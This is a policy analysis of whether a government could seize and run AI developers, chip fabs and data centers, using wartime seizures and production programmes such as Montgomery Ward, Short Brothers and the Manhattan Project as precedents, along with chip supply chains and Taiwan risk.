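The retailer Montgomery Ward handled two-fifths of American mail-order business. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, had promoted the company as essential to the war effort, and it had received tens of thousands of government priority ratings for scarce supplies, according to Lawfare. In April 1944 he rejected a labor board order to extend a union contract, and the workers struck. The government seized the company, and soldiers carried Avery out of his Chicago office while he shouted "To hell with the government!" The Commerce Department ran the company only in name, according to the American Heritage Center's *Defiance and Consequences* (2018). The department returned it on May 9, after the workers had again voted for their union but before a judge had ruled on the seizure.

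The dispute resumed, and on December 28 the Army moved in. The Army did not want the job, but the Commerce Department had performed so poorly that no other agency seemed able to do it. Avery's managers refused to cooperate. The Army had to impound company records, dismiss store managers and senior supervisors, and extend the seizure to sites that had no part in the dispute but were needed to run the others. A district court ruled the seizure illegal but left the Army in place while the government appealed. During the appeal, officers avoided changing much for fear of harming the government's case, and workers grew bitter as they waited for the benefits that the board had ordered. The government won in June 1945, and the Army withdrew in October.

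### Short Brothers

The British government was satisfied with the designs of Short Brothers' Stirling bomber and Sunderland flying boat, but complained that the company built them too slowly. In the House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard's *Short Brothers*, Lord Geddes said the firm had at one time needed about 120,000 hours of labor to build a plane when another manufacturer needed 40,000 for a comparable one. He compared its engineers to the finest coach builders, artists who could not adapt to mass production.

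The government tried milder remedies before it took ownership. An official inquiry blamed the firm's senior executives. The directors then chose a new chairman, Sir Frederick Heaton, but overruled his proposals. Sir Stafford Cripps, the minister of aircraft production, appointed a controller, who reported that he could not succeed without full control of the company. In March 1943 Cripps used Defence Regulation 78, which let him transfer all the shares to people he named. When asked in the Commons why he had not simply requisitioned the company and paid rent, Cripps answered that requisition covered only physical assets, not the business (Hansard, 1943). The Treasury would price the shares at fair market value, and shareholders could appeal to an arbitrator.

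A year later Cripps reported that the factories had delivered 69 percent more aircraft than in the previous twelve months, with fewer workers on average (Hansard 1944). This is the best production result in any of these cases, although Cripps was reporting on his own decision and gave no figures for comparable firms. Some of the gain might have come without him, as workers gained experience. Lord Brabazon, a former minister of aircraft production, had told the Lords that most workers in the industry were new and that the ministry kept changing which models it wanted. When a member of Parliament cited the result and asked Cripps to take over the rest of the aircraft industry, he declined.

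Regulation 78 did not provide for returning the shares. The government mostly owned Short Brothers until the Canadian company Bombardier bought it in 1989, according to *Shorts*, a page on the collectors' website hobbyDB.

### How far the patterns hold

Most American seizures in the first half of the twentieth century settled labor disputes or punished defiance, according to the ABA Journal's *April 8, 1952*. That clearly holds for the plants seized in the 1940s, but it fits the largest takeovers less well. Wilson took the railroads because they were failing under the load, and Cripps took Short Brothers because it built too few bombers. Counts of seizures also give small plants a lot of weight. In August 1944 Roosevelt ordered the Navy to run 99 machine shops around San Francisco in a dispute over overtime, according to Papers Past's *Go-Slow Machine Shops*, a wartime newspaper report. A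 historian could count that as one seizure or as 99, while the entire national rail network counts as one.

The old managers usually stayed if they cooperated. In most of the War Department's seizures, the company ran the plant as the Army's agent, much as AT&T had done for the Post Office. In 1952, Truman's commerce secretary asked the steel companies' presidents to do the same. If managers refused, the government could replace them, but it then had to supervise daily business that its officials barely understood. At Short Brothers, the government replaced the board but kept the chairman.

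Governments returned most of the companies, and the legal terms help explain which ones. The railroad and telephone laws tied federal control to the end of the war. When Roosevelt seized a group of plants in Toledo, Ohio, in November 1944, his order required the Army to leave within 60 days of restoring the plants' productive efficiency. The British regulation set no such limit, and the state kept Short Brothers for decades. The purpose of a seizure also mattered, because an army sent to end a strike can leave when the strike is over, while a government trying to win an AI race would have no equally obvious time to stop.

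The choice of cases could also mislead in other ways. The record omits companies that gave in to a threat of seizure, so it overstates how often owners resisted. Much of the praise comes from the officials who did the seizing, and restarting a plant closed by a strike is an easy way to raise output. All eight cases come from two democracies that won their wars and had legislatures eager to restore normal business. Yet Britain had nationalized its telephone system in peacetime, in 1911, and kept it for decades. A list of wartime seizures also leaves out many state-run companies, including some failures. Brabazon, for example, told the Lords that France's nationalized aircraft industry had never produced a machine worth anything, though he was a friend of private aviation and offered no figures.

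### What carries over to an AI developer

A cloud company resembles AT&T in 1918 in that it runs a large network that already works. Its executives could keep running it under government orders, especially if the government guaranteed their shareholders' returns. The main difficulty would be investment. AT&T spent about $25 million installing 168,000 telephones in the first quarter of 1919, and one of its vice presidents told Congress that a telephone company has to keep building every day. Janson and Yoo conclude that government operation of a network works best when the technology is stable, the risks are well understood and the service needs little new investment. AI compute meets none of these conditions, given how fast chips age and how much companies spend on new clusters. A government could probably keep seized data centers running for some months, but the telephone case gives much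 less reason to think it could keep them up to date.

A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic is a harder target, because it rents most of its hardware and its value lies largely in what its staff can do. The Army could seize a shell factory and get the machines, the blueprints and thousands of workers who still needed their wages. In disputes like those at S. A. Woods and Montgomery Ward, the union wanted the government to enforce its ruling against management. Researchers at an AI company might side with their managers instead, especially if the government had seized the company for refusing a military use that the staff also opposed. A leading developer probably depends on a few hundred people it could not quickly replace. If a tenth of them resigned in protest, the government would still have the model weights, but it might struggle to build the next model.

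Even during the Second World War, the United States could not stop workers from quitting. A bill introduced in February 1943 would have let officials assign men aged 18 to 65 and women aged 18 to 50 to essential jobs if too few people volunteered. The two main union federations and the National Association of Manufacturers all opposed it, and some critics called it a form of slavery prohibited by the Thirteenth Amendment. Congress never passed such a law. In late 1944 the government instead threatened to draft men who left essential work. One Washington journalist reported that in the first two months of 1945, job controls and threats brought 400,000 workers into the most urgent war jobs, while at least 300,000 others left such jobs to look for peacetime work. The government could train replacements for many shell-factory workers who quit, but no government could train a replacement for an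 experienced AI researcher in a few weeks.

The success at Short Brothers was in production, so it is limited evidence that a government could run an AI developer well. The new management built more planes from existing designs, which is what Britain needed in 1943. An AI developer has no comparable production problem, because anyone with the weights can copy a finished model almost for free. It competes by designing better models. Even Brabazon, who defended the takeover, worried about design at Short Brothers. He urged the government to preserve the firm's team spirit and imagination, and warned that civil servants in London would fail if they tried to run such a young industry.

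## How fast wartime economies converted and expanded production

During the Second World War, the American government left most manufacturers under their existing owners and managers instead of seizing them, but it told them what to make, rationed their metal and often paid for their factories. War production rose from 2 percent of national output in 1939 to 10 percent in 1941 and 40 percent in 1943, according to *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*. Truman presented the Defense Production Act as a continuation of these wartime powers, so the wartime record gives some idea of what officials could get from AI companies and chipmakers without taking them over.

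### From priority ratings to rationed metal

President Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942, a month after Pearl Harbor, and put Donald Nelson, an executive at the retailer Sears, in charge. According to Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, the board could make any producer accept a war order and could requisition property. But Nelson let the Army and Navy keep placing their own orders without his approval, so they controlled most of the demand for materials while the board controlled the supply.

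Nelson also inherited a system of priority ratings that was breaking down. Officials rated each contract from A-1, the most urgent, down through the Bs and Cs, and manufacturers had to finish higher-rated work first. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes how "priorities inflation" made the ratings useless. An official who gave a contract less than A-1 risked the blame if it ran late, so A-1 ratings multiplied. Contractors then put the same rating on their orders to suppliers. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, and it later added AA and AAA above them.

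The priority ratings did not increase the supply of metal. If A-1 orders call for 120 tons of copper and the mills have 100, the ratings can't determine which orders go short. In the summer and fall of 1942, scores of production lines stopped briefly for lack of materials. The War Department made the shortages worse by ordering too much. It had locomotive plants build tanks when the country needed locomotives more, and it paid for new factories that had no prospect of getting raw materials.

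Under its first replacement system, the Production Requirements Plan, the board asked every manufacturer to report its contracts and stocks so that officials could decide how much of each material the manufacturer could buy. The plan covered a long list of materials, including many chemicals. The board had too few staff to process the reports, and the armed services disliked the control the plan gave to civilians.

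In November 1942 the board announced the Controlled Materials Plan, designed by the investment banker Ferdinand Eberstadt. It rationed only steel, copper and aluminum, on the theory that almost every weapon needed at least one of them. Each quarter it worked as follows:

1. Contractors calculated how much of each metal they and their subcontractors needed, and reported the total to the agency buying the goods.
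2. Each agency, such as the Army, the Navy or the Maritime Commission, added up its programs and sent the board a request.
3. The board compared the requests with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment.
4. The agency cut its programs to fit and divided the allotment among its main contractors.
5. The contractors kept what they needed and passed the rest to their subcontractors as numbered allotments, which worked like ration tickets.
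6. The mills filled orders that carried an allotment number and reported their shipments to the board.

In the last quarter of 1943, the agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel. The board expected a supply of 15.4 million and allotted 16.7 million, 85 percent of the requests. A general who wanted more tanks now had to give up something else that used steel, whereas under the old system he could ask for a higher rating. The plan also left more decisions to the agencies and their contractors than the old system had, because the board only divided metal among the agencies. There were seven agencies at first, and the U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated Methods Distribution Materials and Fabricated Parts* (1943) listed fourteen by August.

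Historians long credited the plan with the surge in production. The journalist Eliot Janeway, who wrote the most influential account, pointed out that munitions output nearly doubled between 1942 and 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff checked the monthly figures and found that the surge came too early for the plan to have caused it. Munitions output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory in July 1943. Growth had sped up in January 1942, right after Pearl Harbor, and slowed around the end of 1943.

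By then the metal shortage was easing too. Copper production peaked in June 1943 and aluminum in October, and both then fell because orders fell. In the third quarter, the agencies passed on only 93 percent of the carbon steel they had received, which suggests that steel was no longer desperately scarce. Some users also cheated. The office that allocated aluminum to aircraft makers overstated its needs and, for two quarters, did not cut its production plans to match the aluminum it received.

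The plan may still have made factories somewhat more efficient. Labor productivity in the Maritime Commission's shipyards rose about 12 percent between July 1943 and its peak later that year, but Landon-Lane and Rockoff attribute most of this to long production runs. Gropman rates the plan more highly and thinks it solved the problem of controlling what got built and when, although it took up the time of many thousands of people. The monthly figures are strong evidence that the plan did not cause the surge. They are weaker evidence on whether the economy could have sustained its 1943 peak under the old ratings, since cutbacks soon relieved the pressure.

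The eight months between announcement and compulsory operation would matter more for AI because, at its recent growth rate, world AI compute more than doubles in that time. Officials would be dividing a much larger supply by the time their plan took effect. Eberstadt's files also suggest that the board struggled to hire people who understood materials control, and a government trying to ration accelerators would have the same trouble.

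Landon-Lane and Rockoff compare the mobilization to a gold rush. The government offered excellent terms, corporate profits after tax rose about 40 percent from 1939 to 1942, and companies and workers moved into war production for the money. Scherner and Streb (2017) also question the usual account of Germany, which credits the armaments minister Albert Speer with rising output after 1941. Their study of audits at six aircraft firms found steady growth from experience and new capital, following the government's prewar reforms of contracts and production.

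### Public factories, private managers

Many companies hesitated to build war factories with their own money because the plants might not be needed in peacetime. The government responded by creating government-owned, contractor-operated plants. A federal body, often the Defense Plant Corporation, paid for and owned the building and machines, while a private company hired the workers and ran the plant, usually under a lease. The armed services bought the output, often by reimbursing the company's costs and adding a fixed fee. These terms got plants built quickly but gave managers little reason to economize.

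Government-owned plant added about 8 percent to the country's private manufacturing capital in 1941 and 50 percent in 1944, according to *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025). Alcoa, the dominant aluminum company, had been criticized for expanding too slowly. Once the Defense Plant Corporation took on most of the risk, Alcoa built new plants, and production tripled between 1941 and 1943. After the war, the government transferred many of the aluminum plants to two newer companies, Reynolds and Kaiser, which broke Alcoa's monopoly. Public ownership increased competition in this case, unlike Burleson's control of the telephones.

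A government could use the same arrangement for data centers. It would own the chips and choose the work, while a cloud company maintained the site. This would avoid most of the management problems of a seizure, but the government would still have to obtain the chips.

### Cars, aircraft, rubber and the bomb

One of Nelson's first orders stopped car production, and the last civilian car left the line on February 10, 1942. The car industry had more than 500,000 workers and had built 4.7 million cars in 1937. During the war it produced all of the Army's trucks, 80 percent of its tanks and tank parts, and 456,000 of the country's 813,000 aircraft engines. Plants converted faster when the new product was similar to the old one. The Army could buy trucks straight from civilian production lines, but aircraft needed new plants and extensive new tooling.

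Ford's Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan shows how long expanding production could take, even under the country's leading expert in mass production. Construction began in the spring of 1941 and the plant completed its first bomber in September 1942, but it did not approach its planned rate of one bomber an hour until 1944. In the worst month, half the workforce quit.

American industry built 3,100 aircraft in 1937. When Roosevelt called for 50,000 in May 1940, some economists thought the country lacked the capacity, but it built nearly 100,000 in 1944. Monthly output peaked in March 1944, almost four years after Roosevelt's speech, and annual output never reached his later target of 125,000. Early orders gave the industry a start, but by Pearl Harbor it had finished only one in twelve of the aircraft it would build between 1940 and the end of the war.

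The United States depended on foreign suppliers more completely for rubber than for any other material. *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*, a paper by the economist Alexander Field, recounts how Japan had cut off almost all natural rubber by April 1942. Many planners had foreseen the danger. They could stockpile rubber, grow guayule (a desert shrub that contains it) or make synthetic rubber. Chemists already knew how to make it, but American plants produced only about 8,000 tons in 1941. The government financed a new industry, again with private operators, and output passed 750,000 tons in 1944. In the meantime the country used its stockpile and rationed gasoline to save tires. Field finds that the shortage still reduced productivity and harmed the military.

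The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, started without an existing industry. It cost about $22 billion in 2008 dollars over five fiscal years and accounted for 1 percent of federal spending at its peak, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009). The country could easily afford this, but the project had more difficulty getting priority for scarce materials and equipment.

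General Leslie Groves took charge on September 17, 1942, and within two days had secured a higher priority rating and moved to acquire the project's site in Tennessee, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. *Groves takes command*, an article on the history of the Los Alamos laboratory, reports that Nelson's board at first refused him the top rating. The board gave in after Groves threatened to tell the president that the project would have to be canceled.

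Groves won his staff the power to give the top rating, AAA, to individual orders that were especially urgent, but the project as a whole was rated lower. It had only an AA-3 rating in July 1942 and did not reach AA-1 until July 1944, according to *General Priorities Program*, an official history volume. The Army kept the rating level with other war construction to avoid drawing attention to a project it was hiding even from most of Congress. James Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, thought getting the AAA rating was a turning point, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *James B. Conant's Interview*. When copper was too scarce for the magnets that separated uranium, the project borrowed more than 14,000 tons of silver from the Treasury.

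Private companies built and ran the main plants. DuPont built and ran Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, which the Army chose in January 1943. Hanford's first reactor started in September 1944, and the first plutonium reached Los Alamos in February 1945. The first bomb test followed in July, 34 months after Groves took over the project. Japan's atomic project, by contrast, could not keep a high priority as materials grew scarcer, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010).

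### From Korea to the pandemic

During the Korean War, the US government brought back many World War II controls, including the Controlled Materials Plan in 1951, and used the new Defense Production Act (DPA) to finance expansion. *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* (Schadlow, 2025) reports that annual aluminum production rose from 720,000 tons in 1950 to 1.5 million in 1954, and that capacity to make nitrogen rose from 1.6 million to 2.9 million tons by 1955. Generous tax write-offs also encouraged companies to build, so the DPA was not responsible for all of this growth. Even with a large existing aluminum industry, the country took four years to double its output.

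Later governments mostly used the DPA to move particular orders up the queue. The present system has two ratings, DO and the more urgent DX. In 2007 the Pentagon gave a DX rating to armored vehicles that protected troops in Iraq from roadside bombs, which put their makers first in line for steel. Such a rating can greatly help a single urgent program, but if every defense agency obtained one for its AI work, the ratings would again fail to show whose chips should come first.

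Levin (2025) told Congress in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* that the government used the DPA during the COVID-19 pandemic for a $489.4 million contract with General Motors to make 30,000 ventilators. GM received the order in April 2020 and finished deliveries around the end of August. This is the fastest conversion discussed here, but GM had an unusually good head start because it was already working with Ventec, a small ventilator maker, and could copy a proven design. Many of the machines arrived after hospitals had stopped needing them.

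The government also gave priority to vaccine contracts, which helped vaccine makers but hurt patients who needed other drugs. Catalent, which manufactures drugs for other companies, had to make vaccines in production slots reserved for Horizon Therapeutics, and Horizon's treatment for thyroid eye disease ran short in early 2021.

Schadlow notes that the health department struggled to use its DPA powers because it lacked contracting expertise, and that nobody has comprehensively assessed the act's effect on the defense industry. The act's successes are therefore easier to find than its failures.

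### Did pressure make factories more productive?

Output can rise sharply while productivity falls, if the labor and capital used to produce it grow even faster. Economists measure productivity in this sense as total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined input of labor and capital. Two recent bodies of research seem to reach opposite conclusions about total factor productivity in the Second World War.

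Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, found that total factor productivity in American manufacturing fell by 1.4 percent a year over that period, after rising by about 3 percent a year from 1929 to 1941. He estimates that it fell faster during the war, by 5.1 percent a year from 1941 to 1945, a total loss of nearly a fifth.

Field prefers the comparison between 1941 and 1948 because both were essentially peacetime years, with fewer price controls and weapons to distort the figures. He adjusts output for inflation using consumer prices and measures labor by total hours. He also includes government-owned factories in the capital stock. The calculation is:

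productivity growth = output growth − (0.7 × labor growth) − (0.3 × capital growth)

Capital grew by 6.75 percent a year, so it should have added about 2 percentage points to annual output growth. Output growth fell 1.4 points short of what the growth in labor and capital would predict. Field blames sudden changes in what factories made, along with shortages, hoarding and stoppages. Workers learned quickly, but much of what they learned applied only to weapons the country soon stopped making.

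His figures have weaknesses. The 1948 capital stock still included many war plants, so some of the measured decline may reflect equipment poorly suited to peacetime work. The wartime estimates are even less reliable, because nobody sold bombers on an open market and their real value is hard to judge.

*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) studied the aircraft industry using monthly records of labor hours per plane and floor space in use at 61 plants, covering 204 combinations of plant and aircraft model. Between January 1942 and the industry's peak, hours and floor space grew about 2.5-fold while the number of aircraft grew 3.5-fold, implying a productivity gain of roughly 35 percent.

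That comparison does not show that orders caused the gain, since the government may have sent more orders to plants that were already improving. To address this, Ilzetzki used changes in military strategy. When the military wanted more bombers, for example, demand rose at every bomber plant, efficient or not. He therefore predicted each line's orders from the output of all other lines making the same broad type of aircraft. An extra 1 percent of demand raised total factor productivity by about a third of a percent within a year. The gain was about twice as large in plants that were already using their capital most intensively as in the rest. Busy plants had more reason to adopt assembly lines, send work to subcontractors and reduce absenteeism.

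Both findings can be true, because Ilzetzki compares the same model at the same plant over time, while Field's totals include the productivity lost in switching between products. Suppose a factory cuts the labor in a bomber from 100 hours to 50, then switches to a larger bomber that takes 300 hours at first and 150 at the end. Productivity has doubled on each model. If one new bomber is worth two old ones, the factory ends up using 75 hours for each old bomber's worth of output, up from 50 before the switch. If it is worth four old ones, the figure is 37.5 hours, which is an improvement.

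Field compares the B-24 with the B-29, which cost about three times as much on average. Whether bomber production became more efficient depends on how much of that price difference reflected a better plane. Ilzetzki's method also removes disruptions that hit every plant in the same month, so it cannot show that manufacturing as a whole became more efficient. Economist Simon Kuznets's wartime estimates fit this reading. He thought war industries in early 1943 were only about 75 percent as efficient as comparable civilian industries had been in 1939, but were catching up fast.

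For chipmaking, this suggests that a government would do better to order more of an existing accelerator than to demand a new military one. Fabs also produce more usable chips with repetition, as engineers find and remove the causes of defects. Changing the design or manufacturing process would undo some of that progress.

### How chipmaking compares

| Program | Capacity at the start | Product | Time to large output | Foreign dependence |
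|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army trucks | World's largest vehicle industry | Close to civilian models | Months | Rubber |
| Aircraft | Small industry, with car makers to help | Complex, with frequent design changes | Nearly 4 years from Roosevelt's first target to peak | Low |
| Synthetic rubber | A few small plants | Bulk material made by known chemistry | About 2 years after Japan cut off supplies | Replaced a lost import |
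| Atomic bomb | None | New science, very few units | 34 months from Groves's appointment to first test | Much of the uranium ore |
| Korean War aluminum | Large existing industry | Familiar bulk metal | 4 years to double | Imported ore |
| Pandemic ventilators | Proven design and a spare factory | Moderately complex | About 5 months | Some parts |
| AI accelerators | Advanced fabs running near their limits, mostly in Taiwan | More than a thousand manufacturing steps | Months to reassign existing lines, years to build new fabs | Very high |

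The wartime cases involved producing new goods, but a government that wanted only the compute already running could redirect it in days or weeks. Production becomes the constraint when the government wants its total compute to keep growing.

In 1940, the American economy had idle workers and a huge car industry that could switch to making weapons. Chipmaking has less spare capacity. The nearest equivalent to converting a car plant would be switching advanced fab lines from phone and laptop processors to accelerators. Memory makers could also move some ordinary production to high-bandwidth memory. Such changes could bring results within months, since a leading-edge wafer spends about three months in the fab before packaging. But most of the lines are in Taiwan and South Korea, where a US priority order has no direct legal force, and packaging could still delay the finished chips.

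Few other American factories could help make AI chips. Ford could learn to build bombers because assembling aircraft, like assembling cars, involved cutting, riveting and fitting metal parts. A car plant has no equipment that can print a modern chip, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. The Manhattan Project is a better guide to the difficulty of the engineering, but it needed only enough material for a few bombs, and an AI project would need millions of working chips.

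The wartime loss of rubber imports is the closest parallel to dependence on foreign chip suppliers. The United States survived that loss because it had a stockpile and knew how to make a substitute. It could also stockpile accelerators, and it has some advanced fabs. But after two years, a stock of accelerators would have lost much of its value against a rival with access to newer chips, whereas rubber bought in 1940 was still good for making tires in 1942.

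## Whether a state could run the fabs and data centers it took

A government that seizes a data center could put much of it to new use within weeks, because it would also get the staff, software and power supply. A fab is harder to run without its owner's help. It depends on parts, engineers and know-how from companies in several countries, and it makes only one component of an accelerator.

### Why possession is not production

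Chipmakers name their manufacturing processes after lengths in nanometers, using smaller numbers for newer processes, as in TSMC's N4, N3 and N2. The numbers no longer measure any part of a chip. A fab needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines for any process of 5 nanometers or below, according to the OECD's *The chip landscape*, a survey of world chipmaking capacity. Only ASML makes these machines, which are each about the size of a city bus and cost more than 200 million euros.

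Chipmaking machines need constant maintenance. ASML employs around 10,000 people to support its customers, and warns that an idle machine can cost a fab thousands of euros a minute. ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, station staff at fabs full time to calibrate equipment and replace parts.

The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, has prompted debate about how long a fab could last without this help. It would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from servicing advanced fabs in China. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that some experts expect the machines to stop working within a year. Its own, more cautious assessment is that most of the service engineers in China are Chinese and could stay on for higher pay, so replacing parts such as lasers would be the harder problem.

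That debate mostly concerns older machines, since the Netherlands has never let ASML sell EUV machines to China. EUV fabs probably depend on ASML even more. In a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times (2024), unnamed sources said that EUV machines quickly stop without ASML's spare parts and that ASML can shut them off remotely. ASML declined to comment, and nobody has publicly tested the shut-off.

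The US government would have more leverage over toolmakers than China would. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, which make much of the other equipment in a fab, are American. ASML buys lasers from Cymer, its subsidiary in California. If the US government seized a fab in Arizona, the Dutch government would have strong reasons to let ASML keep servicing it.

TSMC's own knowledge would be harder to replace. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026) describes a central control system that gives the company's largest fabs the same recipes and tool settings, so that engineers can apply a fix from one fab at all the others. TSMC's main research center is in Hsinchu, Taiwan. A government that took the Arizona site without TSMC's cooperation could probably keep an established process running for a while, but it would struggle to start up a new one.

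### What American fabs can make

An earlier Georgetown University study, CSET's *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, estimated that Taiwan had about 85 percent of the world's 5-nanometer capacity and the United States had none. The United States now has some leading-edge capacity, nearly all of it in Arizona. TSMC's first fab there produces N4 chips with yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) gives the schedule for most of TSMC's other Arizona fabs, and Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) gives the dates for installing equipment.

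| Arizona plant | Process | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first fab | N4 | In volume production since late 2024 |
| TSMC, second fab | N3 | Equipment due from late 2026, volume production in the second half of 2027 |
| TSMC, third fab | N2 and its successor A16 | Equipment due in September 2027, volume production by the end of the decade |
| TSMC, fourth fab | N2 and A16 | Under construction |
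| TSMC, fifth fab | Not announced | Broke ground on December 4 |
| Intel, Fab 52 | 18A, a rival to N2 | In production, with room for about 40,000 wafers a month |
| Amkor packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Expected to open in 2027 or 2028 |
| TSMC packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction, due before 2029 |

Taiwan is still far ahead of the United States in advanced chipmaking. Tom's Hardware estimates that TSMC will reach about 90,000 N2 wafers a month in Taiwan by the end of 2026, more than twice the full capacity of Intel's Fab 52. According to the OECD, the United States has more than half as much capacity as Taiwan for logic chips below 20 nanometers, but that category includes processes several generations too old for a competitive accelerator. Intel's newest process reached the market in early 2026 in a PC processor, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May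 2026* (2026). Nvidia would have to redesign its accelerators to use that process.

Even so, a rough calculation suggests that packaging and memory would hold back American production before wafers did. Assume that the government reserved 20,000 wafers a month at TSMC's first Arizona fab for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators. TSMC describes the output of its whole Arizona campus only as tens of thousands of wafers a month, so this figure is a guess. Each wafer has room for about 60 of Blackwell's logic dies, and each accelerator needs two. If two-thirds of the dies worked, the fab would supply:

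20,000 wafers × 60 dies × 2/3 ÷ 2 = enough dies for 400,000 accelerators a month

That is almost five million a year, a huge supply by current standards. It would leave fewer chips for TSMC's other customers, including Apple, which expects more than 100 million from the fab in 2026.

The United States could finish few of those accelerators. All 11 of TSMC's advanced packaging plants are in Taiwan. I-Connect007 reported that Blackwell wafers made in Arizona would still go there for TSMC to connect each pair of dies to eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Intel has an advanced packaging plant in New Mexico, but engineers would have to adapt the accelerator to Intel's methods. TSMC's executives expect their Arizona packaging plant to open before 2029, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). The high-bandwidth memory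 comes mostly from two South Korean companies.

A government could not quickly end this dependence by building new fabs. Epoch AI estimates that a new leading-edge fab takes four to five years, and that a major upgrade to an existing one takes about two, largely because ASML's equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026) relays more optimistic press reports that TSMC has cut its American build times from about three years to between one and a half and two. But chip production starts well after the building is finished. TSMC completed the structure of its second Arizona fab in 2025 and expects volume production about two years later. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, believes the United States would probably need decades to match Taiwan's network of suppliers and skilled workers.

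### A war over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan would cut off most new accelerators. Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war between the United States and China over the island would cost the world $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6 percent of global GDP, and expected a severe shortage of logic chips (Insurance Journal, 2026). CSET judged that the United States would probably lose all access to Taiwan's chipmaking capacity.

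China could not count on capturing working fabs. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that "nobody can control TSMC by force" and that an invasion would leave its factories inoperable. Without ASML's parts and engineers, Chinese officials would find it very hard to restart them.

A blockade might stop the fabs without any attack on them. Semafor's *Iran war exposes risks to the AI boom* (2026) pointed out that Taiwan and South Korea rely heavily on fossil fuels, helium and other materials shipped through the Strait of Hormuz. That war was thousands of miles away, and a blockade of Taiwan could cut off these supplies from every direction.

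Losing Taiwan would make existing data centers more valuable to an American state project, because they could keep running and no rival could buy large numbers of new accelerators to overtake them. China would still have its own fabs, but the OECD puts their advanced logic capacity at only a quarter of Taiwan's, and they lack EUV machines. The loss would therefore give the US government a stronger motive to commandeer data centers.

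### How quickly data centers can change jobs

Cloud companies reassign chips every day. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's customers can reserve 512 GPUs for an initial two weeks, and that Google's can reserve up to 1,024 TPUs with six hours to three days of notice. Officials could use the same systems on a much larger scale by telling operators to refuse new bookings and let existing ones run out. They could also interrupt training runs. Developers regularly save copies of a model's weights, so they would lose only the work done since the last copy.

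Handing an entire site to a different developer takes longer. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a leading AI company, estimates that it would take weeks if the new developer had the skill to run the site. Moving data could take much of that time. A developer with 100 petabytes of training data, much of it video, would need 23 days to copy it over a 400-gigabit-per-second link. The new team would also have to install its software and find faulty chips.

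A state could need months to start using chips that a company designed for its own use. Most AI developers know Nvidia's GPUs and their software, CUDA, but Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips use different software. A model's weights transfer easily, but engineers must adapt the code that runs the model and check that training still behaves as expected. Standard programming tools do much of the translation, and AI coding agents can speed up the rest. Some developers also have a head start, such as Anthropic, which already uses all three kinds of chip. A state project could avoid most of the delay by having Google's engineers keep running TPUs on work they already know.

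Training a single model across several sites is also hard without fast links between them. During training, chips repeatedly combine the corrections they have calculated for the model's weights. For a model with two trillion weights, at two bytes per correction, one full exchange involves 4 terabytes. That would take 32 seconds over a link of one terabit a second, and less than one second over a link of 50 terabits a second. A large training run may make an exchange every few seconds, so the slower link would leave expensive chips idle. Engineers can make exchanges less frequent, though training may become less efficient. Otherwise the government must wait for new fiber or give each site separate work.

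Electricity is a reason to leave the chips where they are. If the operator stays, its utility contracts can continue unchanged, whereas moving a million accelerators to one secure location would require a new power supply. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, large transformers take more than two years on average to arrive in North America, and sometimes five. Large gas turbines take two to three years or more, and GE Vernova, a leading manufacturer, has sold out through 2028. Priority orders could move the government up those queues but would delay other power projects.

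### What users and lenders would lose

Most of the chips a state project would take are already in use, so seizing them could disrupt the services that run on them. In October 2025, a fault at an Amazon data center in northern Virginia disrupted banking, logistics and government operations. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* attributes more than 6.5 million website outages to it. Seizing accelerators could be less disruptive, because they support fewer basic services than the ordinary servers involved in that failure and officials could phase in the seizure. But the Pentagon's cloud program uses the same commercial infrastructure as private customers. Officials would have to learn what each workload does before switching it off, or they might accidentally shut down a military system.

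The owners would lose a lot of revenue. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site with Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 percent of the site's upfront cost, and many owners borrow to buy them.

Suppose an owner borrowed $3 billion at 8 percent interest, repayable in equal monthly installments of about $61 million over five years. The owner could keep up its payments if the government paid market rent on time, but would need to find $730 million elsewhere if it had to sue and wait a year for compensation. Many project loans also let lenders demand early repayment if a government takes the property.

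Lenders could lose money even at sites the government left alone. AI developers have contracted to buy billions or tens of billions of dollars' worth of compute, assuming they can keep raising money. A developer that lost half its compute might also lose the customers whose payments covered the other half, and it then couldn't pay its cloud providers.

Investors might also stop funding new data centers. jhallard thinks a single demonstration that nationalization was possible would lower valuations across the industry. If the largest American technology companies cut their planned $670 billion of spending in 2026 by a tenth, they would invest $67 billion less, which is more than twice the Pentagon's total DPA request for 2027. A government that wanted computing power to keep growing might have to replace much of the lost private investment.

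### Knowledge that nobody has written down

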